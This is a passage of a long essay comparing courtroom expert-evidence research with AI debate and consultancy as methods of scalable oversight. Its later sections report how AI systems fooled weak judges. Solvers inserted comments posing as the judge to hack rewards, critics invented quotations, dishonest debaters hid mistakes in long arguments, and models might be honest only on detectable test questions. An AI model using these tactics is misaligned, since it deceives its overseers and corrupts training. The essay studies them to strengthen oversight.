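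The bet solved the problem that had defeated the earlier attempts, because both sides wanted to attend. Two people will normally accept an even wager only if each expects to win, so the method attracts confident opponents but won't bring in a utility company that would rather not discuss its power line. It also doesn't ensure that the opponents are evenly matched. Miller may have won because he had the better case or because he was the better debater, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

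No one can yet check whether the verdict was correct, either. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group said the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak. Earlier that year the CIA had leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence.

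## Experiments in which the right answer was known

Courts, like the judges of the COVID-19 wager, rarely learn whether they were right. To measure accuracy, an experimenter has to pick questions with known answers, give the answers to the experts, and withhold them from the people who must decide. Such questions are less like those in a lawsuit.

### Rival experts and maths problems

The American political scientists Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins ran the most useful of these experiments with 324 students at a large public university, and published the results in *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008) and *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009).

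The students answered maths problems from the SAT, an entrance test for American universities. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second limit. Students earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters drew two students at random before each problem, showed them the right answer, and let each recommend an answer to the rest.

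One of these experts earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who didn't. The other expert's pay worked the opposite way. With 11 students answering, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50. The students knew that only one expert would gain from their correct answers, but not which one. Both experts could lie. They stayed anonymous, and the experimenters drew again for the next problem, so nobody could build a reputation.

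Some groups also had one of these additions:

- **Reasons.** Each expert had three turns to defend an answer and respond to the other expert. Experts could choose from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or write their own, and the students then read the exchange. Reasons were free in one version and cost the expert $1 a turn in another.
- **Checking.** The experimenter corrected any false recommendation before the students received it, either every time or with a 50% chance.
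- **Fines.** An expert who recommended the wrong answer paid $1, $5 or $15.

The version with reasons closely resembles AI debate, with students in place of the AI systems.

### What the experts' evidence was worth

The 2009 article estimates average earnings per problem for less skilled and more skilled students, grouped by SAT maths score. It also separates hard problems, which fewer than half of the control group solved, from easy ones.

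| Condition | Less skilled | More skilled | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 cents | 16 cents | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Rival experts, no reasons | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Rival experts, free reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Rival experts, reasons at $1 a turn | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| Rival experts, certain checking | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Students gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one, so doubling their average earnings per question, in cents, gives the margin of right over wrong answers in percentage points. Less skilled students earned 9 cents per question working alone, a margin of 18 points, and 27 cents with free reasons, a margin of 54 points. If they left nothing blank, they answered 59% of questions correctly alone and 77% with free reasons.

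Rival experts who only named an answer gave most students little help. Less skilled students earned slightly less than they did alone, and more skilled students earned slightly more. When the experts disagree, a student who can't solve the problem learns nothing from their recommendations, because either expert could be the friendly one.

But the hostile expert sometimes told the truth, and students who received the same answer from both experts tended to trust it. They were nearly always right, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice. Receiving two true statements raised the chance of a right answer by 37 percentage points.

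In 2008 Boudreau and McCubbins concluded from this that competition by itself induces enough honesty to improve jurors' decisions. That overstates the result, because the gain came from problems on which the rivals agreed, and a court has little to decide when experts agree. In 2009 Boudreau and McCubbins wrote more cautiously that competition alone had tended not to help students overall.

Reasons helped much more, even though the hostile expert always lied in these versions and the friendly one never did. A student who can't solve a problem unaided may still spot the flaw in an argument for the wrong answer. However, the benefit was mostly confined to easy problems, where free reasons raised earnings from 25 cents under competition alone to 45 cents. On hard problems, students earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without them.

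Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the exchanges on hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. The comparison slightly understates the value of giving reasons, since some of the 13 cents probably came from problems on which both experts told the truth, which never happened when they had to give reasons. Students working alone earned only 2 cents on hard problems, so the reasons may have helped. But 12 cents is a margin of only 24 points, compared with 76 under certain checking.

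Mock-jury research has had similar results. Hearing an opposing expert criticise a flawed study seems to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad, according to *Expert Evidence*, a summary on the website of Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who studies jurors.

### Checking and fines

When checking was certain, the students knew that both recommendations were true, which is like having an infallible neutral expert. Following the recommendations every time would have earned them 50 cents a problem, but the less skilled students earned only 26 cents and the more skilled 32. Boudreau and McCubbins blame boredom, mistakes and curiosity about what would happen. They point to an earlier experiment that paid people for predicting heads on an unseen coin toss, however the coin landed. Only 86% of the predictions were heads. So some errors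 in any such experiment have nothing to do with the quality of the evidence.

Boudreau and McCubbins compare checking to cross-examination, but a cross-examiner can't replace a false answer with the true one. The tribunal still has to work out whether the questions exposed a mistake or only embarrassed the witness, as with the question about the coefficient of expansion of brass.

Fines also increased truth-telling. Under the $15 fine, an expert who lied and fooled all 11 students would still lose $9.50, while an honest expert could lose at most $5.50, so honesty was always the better choice financially. The $1 fine raised truth-telling by 41 percentage points, almost as much as the 44 points for the $15 fine, even though a successful lie could still be profitable.

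These results are encouraging for rules that punish experts who mislead a court. However, the experimenters could fine every lie because they knew the right answers, and courts don't. Fines also won't deter an expert who sincerely holds a mistaken view, and a litigant who approaches enough specialists may well find such an expert.

### Did reasons close the skill gap?

Boudreau and McCubbins also claim that exchanging reasons closes the gap between less and more skilled students. Their evidence is that they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, which is weak support because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference.

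When reasons were free, the more skilled students earned 7 cents more than the less skilled, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 cents in favour of the less skilled to 22 cents in favour of the more skilled. The gap in the control group was the same 7 cents, but it was statistically significant because the interval was narrower, from 4 to 11 cents. When reasons cost $1 a turn, the gap was 11 cents, nearly as large as the 12 cents under competition alone.

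Each group's gains also contradict the claim. Free reasons raised both groups' earnings by 18 cents over what they earned working alone. Reasons at $1 a turn raised the earnings of the less skilled by 15 cents and those of the more skilled by 19 cents. So reasons helped both groups, but there is no good evidence that they helped the less skilled catch up.

There is better evidence that fines closed the gap. Under the $15 fine, less skilled students earned 35 cents and more skilled students earned 36. Students who know that both experts have every reason to be honest only need to believe them, which takes no mathematical skill.

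Even the "less skilled" students had SAT maths scores up to the 87th percentile. The differences between jurors, or between a judge and an engineer, could be much larger.

Some of the other results look like noise. When recommendations had a 50% chance of being checked, students lost an average of 9 cents on each hard problem. Students earned 43 cents when the experimenters added a $1 fine for lies that the check caught, but only 14 cents when the fine was $2. It is hard to see why a larger fine would help so much less. The particular experts and problems in each version probably mattered, so a difference of ten cents between two versions deserves little weight. The large effect of always checking recommendations on hard problems is more trustworthy because it appeared in all three versions, with and without an added fine.

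### When rivals ought to reveal the truth

The economists Milgrom and Roberts studied the same question with a mathematical model in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They assume that the parties' information can be verified, so the parties can hide facts but can't invent them. They find that hearing from a single interested party may be enough to reach the right decision if the decision-maker is well informed and suspicious.

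Suppose a judge knows that a manufacturer has run ten safety tests. If the manufacturer shows the judge six passes, the judge can assume that the other four were failures. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to show every pass, and the judge learns the full result without hearing from anyone else.

A judge who doesn't know how many tests took place can't reason this way. An opponent with the same results solves the problem by producing the failures. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reduce or even remove the need for a knowledgeable judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that it is not generally enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

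The experts in the experiment with the maths problems could state falsehoods, which violated the main assumption. Checking their statements with certainty restored it. Expert evidence in court usually falls between these two conditions, because a judge can confirm that a test result is genuine but often can't confirm that it supports the expert's conclusion.

A newer model, in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020), gives opponents an even stronger role. Rivals influence a decision-maker by choosing which experiments to run, and any gain for one is a loss for the other. If there are only two possible answers and at least one rival has a real stake in what the decision-maker learns, the decision-maker always learns the truth in equilibrium (when no rival can do better by changing its own choices). Models of this type assume that the decision-maker sees the results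 and interprets them correctly, but a lay judge finds that interpretation difficult.

### Silence and the burden of proof

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compared an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who hears two opposing parties. The adversarial procedure did better even when the investigating arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. Shin attributed the advantage to the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither party proves its case.

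As a simplified example, suppose two answers are equally likely, and an investigating arbitrator finds proof of the right one 60% of the time and otherwise guesses. The arbitrator will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the claimant has an 80% chance of holding proof of the right answer and the defendant a 40% chance, which also averages 60%. Each party produces the proof only if it helps its own case.

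If neither side produces anything, the arbitrator should decide against the claimant, who would probably have had proof if the claim were true. The arbitrator is then right every time the defendant deserves to win and 80% of the time when the claimant does, or 90% overall. Putting the burden on the defendant instead would reduce accuracy to 70%. If both sides were equally likely to hold proof, the procedure would be no better than the arbitrator's own investigation.

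Judges can apply this lesson without mathematics. They should count silence against the side that would have found the evidence if it existed. American food law similarly required the manufacturer of aspartame to show that the sweetener was safe.

### Paying people to look for evidence

Another argument for opposing advocates is that they have more reason to search for evidence. *Advocates*, by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), models a decision-maker who can't observe how hard people search and can reward them only according to the decision. Suppose a government hires one investigator to look for evidence both for and against a new road, and pays a bonus if the evidence justifies a change of plan. An investigator who has found a good argument for the road would lose the bonus by finding an equally good argument against it, because the two cancel out. If the government pays only when the plan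 stays the same, the investigator can do nothing and still collect. Hiring one person to argue for the road and another to argue against it gives both a reason to search.

Advocates, however, have a reason to hide whatever hurts their case. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model this by assuming that each party produces its most favourable piece of evidence and that the court relies on the difference between the two. They compare this with an investigating judge who averages a sample, and neither method is always better.

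Suppose five comparable houses sold for $90,000, $100,000, $100,000, $110,000 and $200,000. The average is $120,000, but a court that hears only the two extremes and splits the difference gets $145,000. The one unusual sale distorts the adversarial estimate more. If the sales were spread evenly, the midpoint of the extremes would be a good estimate, and the court would need to hear only two figures.

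Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the judge-led procedure. But the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate, so the judge-led procedure can still be better overall, since the state controls the spending. This supports the earlier point that a neutral expert is most valuable when one side can't afford its own.

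### Partisan and neutral investigators

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tried to test these ideas in the laboratory. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a stabbing case where the main question was whether the defendant had acted in self-defence. The students bought facts with points that they believed would affect their pay. Each new fact took more points than the last, much as real investigations get harder. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

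The experimenters told half of the students to win for a client and the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured that student's side, so they knew the true balance of the evidence, although no verdict could be right or wrong.

Partisans searched harder when their case was weak. When only 25% of the facts were favourable, they bought an average of 26 facts, while the neutral students bought about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. The neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found, but the partisans withheld almost everything that hurt their clients.

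The averages show how this could mislead a judge. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts and the one with the strong case bought 17. About 7 facts in the first collection and 13 in the second would have favoured the student who found them. If both students passed on only those facts, the judge would see a split of 35% to 65%, when the true split was 25% to 75%. The weaker side's extra effort reveals more of its facts, but it also makes the case look closer than it is.

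In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*, the psychologist Diamond and the law professor Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would behave like this. Each student had only one case to win, whereas an overworked public defender might settle a weak case and spend the time on a better one.

### One presenter or two

Another experiment in the book tested whether opposing presentations protect a decision-maker from prejudice. Half of the participants first read a series of cases in which the kind of conduct at issue had mostly been unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 facts about a new case, 25 for each side. Some heard all 50 from one presenter, and others heard each side's facts from a separate presenter.

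The earlier cases influenced people's decisions more when a single presenter gave both sides. Since the evidence was evenly balanced, this influence was a distortion. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect bias from opposing presenters and discount what they hear, but are less critical of someone who seems balanced. This fits the worry that jurors pay less attention to the quality of a neutral expert's testimony. Whoever spoke last also had more influence, which is a reason to let opposing experts take turns on each issue.

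Thibaut and Walker thought their results showed that the Anglo-American system was superior to the continental European one. Diamond and Zeisel objected that some of the "inquisitorial" procedures in the laboratory were "only parodies of the real world". In one version, the judge received information only by questioning the parties and decided when to stop. In continental courts, lawyers mostly suggest which evidence to hear, and they can ask their own questions after the judge has finished. The experiments are better evidence about the value of having two presenters than about the difference between German and American courts.

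Thibaut and Walker also found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure, even though France and Germany don't use it. Their preference doesn't show that the procedure is more accurate. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that litigants' views of how well the adversarial system produces truth and justice depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not. A court therefore can't use litigants' views of the adversarial system to judge whether an outcome was correct.

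Block, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested how well questioning by the judge and questioning by the parties uncover hidden facts. Questioning by the judge worked better when only one party knew the decisive fact, and questioning by the parties worked better when the opponent had some clue to it.

An opponent who knows nothing has no idea what to ask. Two experts arguing over published studies can read the same material, so each should be able to question the other effectively. But when the dispute depends on a company's unpublished test results, a judge who can demand documents and ask questions may do better than an opponent who doesn't know that the tests took place.

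## Using these precedents in AI debate and consultancy

Debate resembles Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, with AI systems in place of the rival experts. AI safety researchers hope debate will provide scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when a system knows more or reasons better than the people checking it.

### How debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI set out rules for AI debate. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks one winner, the system that gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains both systems to win as often as possible.

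"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to see why the passport matters once a debater mentions it. The exchange stays short because it follows one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the two destinations.

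The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that gives a false answer is easy to beat, and training should push both systems towards honesty. The developer can then use the trained system's answers without holding a debate. A trial decides one case, whereas a debate mainly serves to train a system that will later answer many other questions.

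A mathematical analogy suggests that debate could help a weak judge settle very hard questions. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. One system states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so the opponent names that half. They keep halving until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If both systems played perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. OpenAI offered this only as an analogy. Real systems don't play perfectly, and few disputed questions can be divided so neatly.

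In the 2018 experiment, the judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. The experiment showed that an opponent can counter selective evidence, but it didn't test what happens when experts make claims the judge can't verify.

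OpenAI's comparison with expert witnesses is inexact because parties to a lawsuit have fixed sides, whereas AI debaters may choose their answers, even the same one. Most later experiments have assigned sides anyway. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in a single argument. This keeps debates short and suits mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole proof. It suits medical diagnoses less well, since a doctor may misread one symptom and still be right about the disease. The suggested remedy is to make debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

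### Cross-examining earlier copies

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how an OpenAI team tested debate in the second half of 2019, with people playing the AI systems. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

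Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new ones. The team responded by narrowing the dispute round by round. Each debater made a few short claims, objected to the other's, and had to concede or contest each objection to their own. The next round dealt with a single contested objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last, very narrow dispute.

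Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. When an opponent attacked a claim, they said they had meant something else. So the team added a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copies can't communicate with each other, and the debater can quote their answers to the judge. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail of its story in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed target, or risk a contradiction that a judge who knows no physics can recognise. Courts have a weaker version of this safeguard when they keep ordinary witnesses outside until they testify. Human debaters can't be copied, so with them the team could only imitate this cross-examination, for instance by using teams of two.

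Cross-examination doesn't help much against an argument that is too large for either debater to understand. A dishonest debater can hide a small mistake in a long argument. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, and under some debate rules the judge then accepts the argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Judges could instead reject any argument that nobody can check, but they would then also reject some sound ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a modified form of debate in 2025 to reduce the problem.

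### Trials of debate against consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate. Judges answered questions about a story, seeing only the passages that the experts chose to reveal. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates between skilled people than after consultancies, but debates between copies of the AI model GPT-4 didn't have the same benefit. According to a summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

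*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid a text from the judge, but used AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, whether or not the consultants were right.

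In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out a weakness in this comparison. The AI judge believed its consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong in half of the cases, such a judge can be right in at most 60%, even if it disagrees only when the consultant is wrong. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), he and two colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, whose confidence more closely matched its accuracy. They also trained the debaters by having them compete against themselves. Debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

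All of these judges lacked a text that the experts could read. In that situation, an opponent may help simply by quoting the passage the other side left out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem but may not be able to solve it. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These tasks better match the difficulty of supervising a more capable system, so this result matters more than the successes with hidden texts.

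Two newer trials tested people who already held opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each procedure.

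| Trial | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

People did better with debate in both trials. The COVID-19 trial gives stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy, because the ten-point gap between the final scores was statistically significant. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, the final scores were nine points apart, but going by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce a gap that large. The debate group also started below 50%, and people who are partly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again.

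Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse after both procedures, although its decline after debate was not quite statistically significant.

Some researchers object that consultancy is an unfairly weak comparison, because a developer would normally ask a system for its best answer, not order it to defend a wrong one half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this problem by having a "proposer" choose and defend its own answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle. In debate, a critic also agreed or disagreed with the answer. The judge could see the whole problem in both debate and consultancy.

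Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer could test whether the critic is the more accurate of the two and whether the judge checks its objections.

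### When the verdict trains the expert

An expert whose side wins a lawsuit may testify the same way next time, but the verdict changes little else. In AI training, the judge's verdict is the reward, and the developer adjusts the system to earn more of it. If the judge consistently prefers confident answers, training will produce confident answers whether or not they're right, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

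Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read the solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the right answers but, except in a comparison run, used them only to measure accuracy.

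Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, because the solver had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely stayed there. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the answers. The gain at the peak is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

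Other results are less encouraging. In similar work the same year, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic started inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the question. The solver still became more accurate than it did without a critic, so debate training can improve answers without making the debaters honest.

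*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) outlines a structured argument that a system is safe to use, known as a safety case. It argues that debate training can help make a system honest. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, this requires the debates to produce a reward that developers can trust, training to converge, the system to explore enough alternatives during training, and some answer to obfuscated arguments. The maths results are encouraging about the reward, but the invented quotations show how much a reward for winning can differ from a reward for honesty.

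The judge's position may also get worse as AI systems become more persuasive. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, so it seems unwise to leave a human judge alone with a single AI consultant. In a debate, the AI at least faces an opponent of similar skill.

### A neutral critic

A court-appointed expert can tell the judge that either side is right. The closest AI equivalent is the critic used by Elasky and colleagues, which could agree with the proposer. It helped some judges, but in the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges checked far fewer claims after the critic responded. There is a similar worry that lawyers and judges may examine a neutral human expert's testimony less closely.

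Kenton and colleagues tried to make a critic neutral by using an "Honest Broker" prompt to instruct it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious mistakes. But they still rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved just like a critic they had told to attack. A court-appointed expert who gets paid only if one side loses has the same conflict of interest.

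The team also tried using the known answers to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although in a separate test it had learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. So the difficulty was mostly in persuading the judge, who may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. A developer who wants a neutral critic should probably start with the critic's reward, then check whether the judge can use what the critic provides.

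### A joint report

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced debate with something close to the experts' meeting before a trial. Two different AI models gave conflicting answers to a graduate-level question, then exchanged arguments for up to five turns. Each tried to find the crux of the disagreement and could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer. The researchers used 620 questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

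| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Models trying to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Debate did no better than that, and did worse than letting the judge read each model's arguments separately. The cooperative method did better than both, but a judge who always trusted the stronger model in each pair would have beaten every method in the table, because that model's initial answer was right 64.6% of the time on average. A real judge, though, might not know which model to trust.

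The cooperative method also left the judge with little to do. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. In roughly a third of cases the models agreed on the wrong answer, even though one of them had begun with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap", the AI version of the false consensus that Edmond feared among neurosurgeons. If the joint report also recorded each model's original answer and the reason for any change, as the English rules require of human experts, the judge would have something to check.

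Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions honestly, and consider debate and their method similarly vulnerable if they don't. That seems optimistic, because a system willing to concede is at a disadvantage against one that never does, whereas debate at least keeps the honest side arguing. Pressure to agree may also reduce accuracy. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus after a debate, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

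### Questions between the experts

Concurrent evidence relies on experts answering each other. The most developed AI version is the OpenAI team's cross-examination of earlier copies of a debater. The team thought this helped in practice, but its informal tests didn't measure how much.

The evidence on whether rebuttals help is mixed. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates and found no measurable change, so almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. But when they prevented the judge from reasoning at length, letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including mainly when the judge is too weak to check the first objection without help.

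AI debate can remove some of the unfairness that human experts complain about in joint sessions. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and then repeated every debate with the positions swapped. Neither side could gain from always having the last word. A court could also use simultaneous rounds by having its experts exchange written answers.

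### Checking statements and excluding arguments

Developers can automate some of the checking that helped Boudreau and McCubbins's students on hard problems. OpenAI specified that debaters should reveal parts of any document that is too long for the judge to read, and that debate works only if they can't falsify those parts. In the trials with hidden stories, judges relied on such quotations. A program that compared each quotation with the solution would also have caught the quotations the critic invented in the Google DeepMind runs. But an accurate quotation can still mislead, and no simple program can check an inference.

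Evidence law keeps some arguments away from the tribunal because they could mislead it. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. Other rules limit the use of a person's character, past convictions or out-of-court statements. These rules reflect long experience of arguments that influence jurors more than they should. In AI debate, a developer could penalise such arguments during training, or have a separate program remove them before the judge reads the transcript. Removing them could work better than a trial without a jury, where the judge has to read inadmissible material before deciding to ignore it.

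The Google DeepMind team tried a crude exclusion rule, a limit on the length of the critic's objections. Without a limit, the objections grew longer and the critic won on nearly every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes, where the judge needs the most help. A rule about content, such as deleting any text that claims to come from the judge, seems more promising. Training would still reward whatever misleading arguments the rule missed, so developers would have to keep updating it.

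### Written findings

A science court would have published a report on the facts. Most AI judges in these trials only choose a winner or estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The structured debates of 2019 come closer to this kind of report, because the judge rules on one narrow claim that someone else can later check.

Written reasons could also warn developers that a judge is failing. In the baseline runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as training went on, and increasingly repeated the solver's steps. Developers could have noticed both changes without knowing the right answers.

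OpenAI also proposed a way to record that a question is unanswerable. The judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise the safest strategy would be to claim that nobody can know anything.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Opposing experts in a lawsuit usually have different training and careers, but AI debaters are often copies of one model. OpenAI pointed out that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways that the other can't refute, and using copies avoids this. But copies may make the same mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. An equally accurate opponent whose errors were unrelated would know the right answer to 16 of those 20, but one with identical errors would know none.

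Finding a flaw can be easier than avoiding it, which partly answers this worry. In the trial by Elasky and colleagues, the same model was both proposer and critic, and the critic still exposed wrong answers. Developers could also use different models as debaters. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy after discussing a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model did slightly worse. That result concerns judges, but debaters with different blind spots would probably help for the same reason.

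It may also be impossible to find a neutral expert as capable as the system under examination. A court that can't find a neutral rheumatologist in Oregon can look in Seattle, but when the system is the most capable one available, any equal is probably a copy or a closely related system. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic needs to be better than the judge at spotting mistakes, which is a lower standard than matching the proposer. But Elasky and colleagues also cite a study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025), in which debate did best at a given gap in ability and every method became less successful as the gap widened.

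Reputation and the threat of perjury charges give human experts reasons to be careful, but neither transfers easily to AI, because a model has no career to protect and imprisoning one makes no sense. Training penalises a debater that loses, but it also rewards lies that the judge believes.

Developers can still use fines like those in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments. They can mix in unmarked questions whose answers they know and penalise every false claim on those questions. A debater that can't tell which questions have known answers has to treat every question as a test, but one that can tell might be honest only on those questions. Training on questions with known answers can also improve the judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan to do this extensively, while the vaccine court's special masters have to learn mostly from cases whose true answers nobody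 knows.

The last difference is volume. A trial may take days, but even ten-minute debates are too slow for training if people judge them all, since a million would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formally analyzes how much of a debate a judge has to inspect. OpenAI suggested training an AI model to predict the human judge's verdicts and using it for most debates. This model could be less capable than the debaters, provided that judging is easier than debating.

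The trials with AI judges make this reply less reassuring, because debate helped people more consistently than it helped models. A developer can at least measure the problem by showing the same debates to people and to the AI judge and comparing their verdicts. This will reveal where the people and the AI judge disagree, but not where both are wrong.
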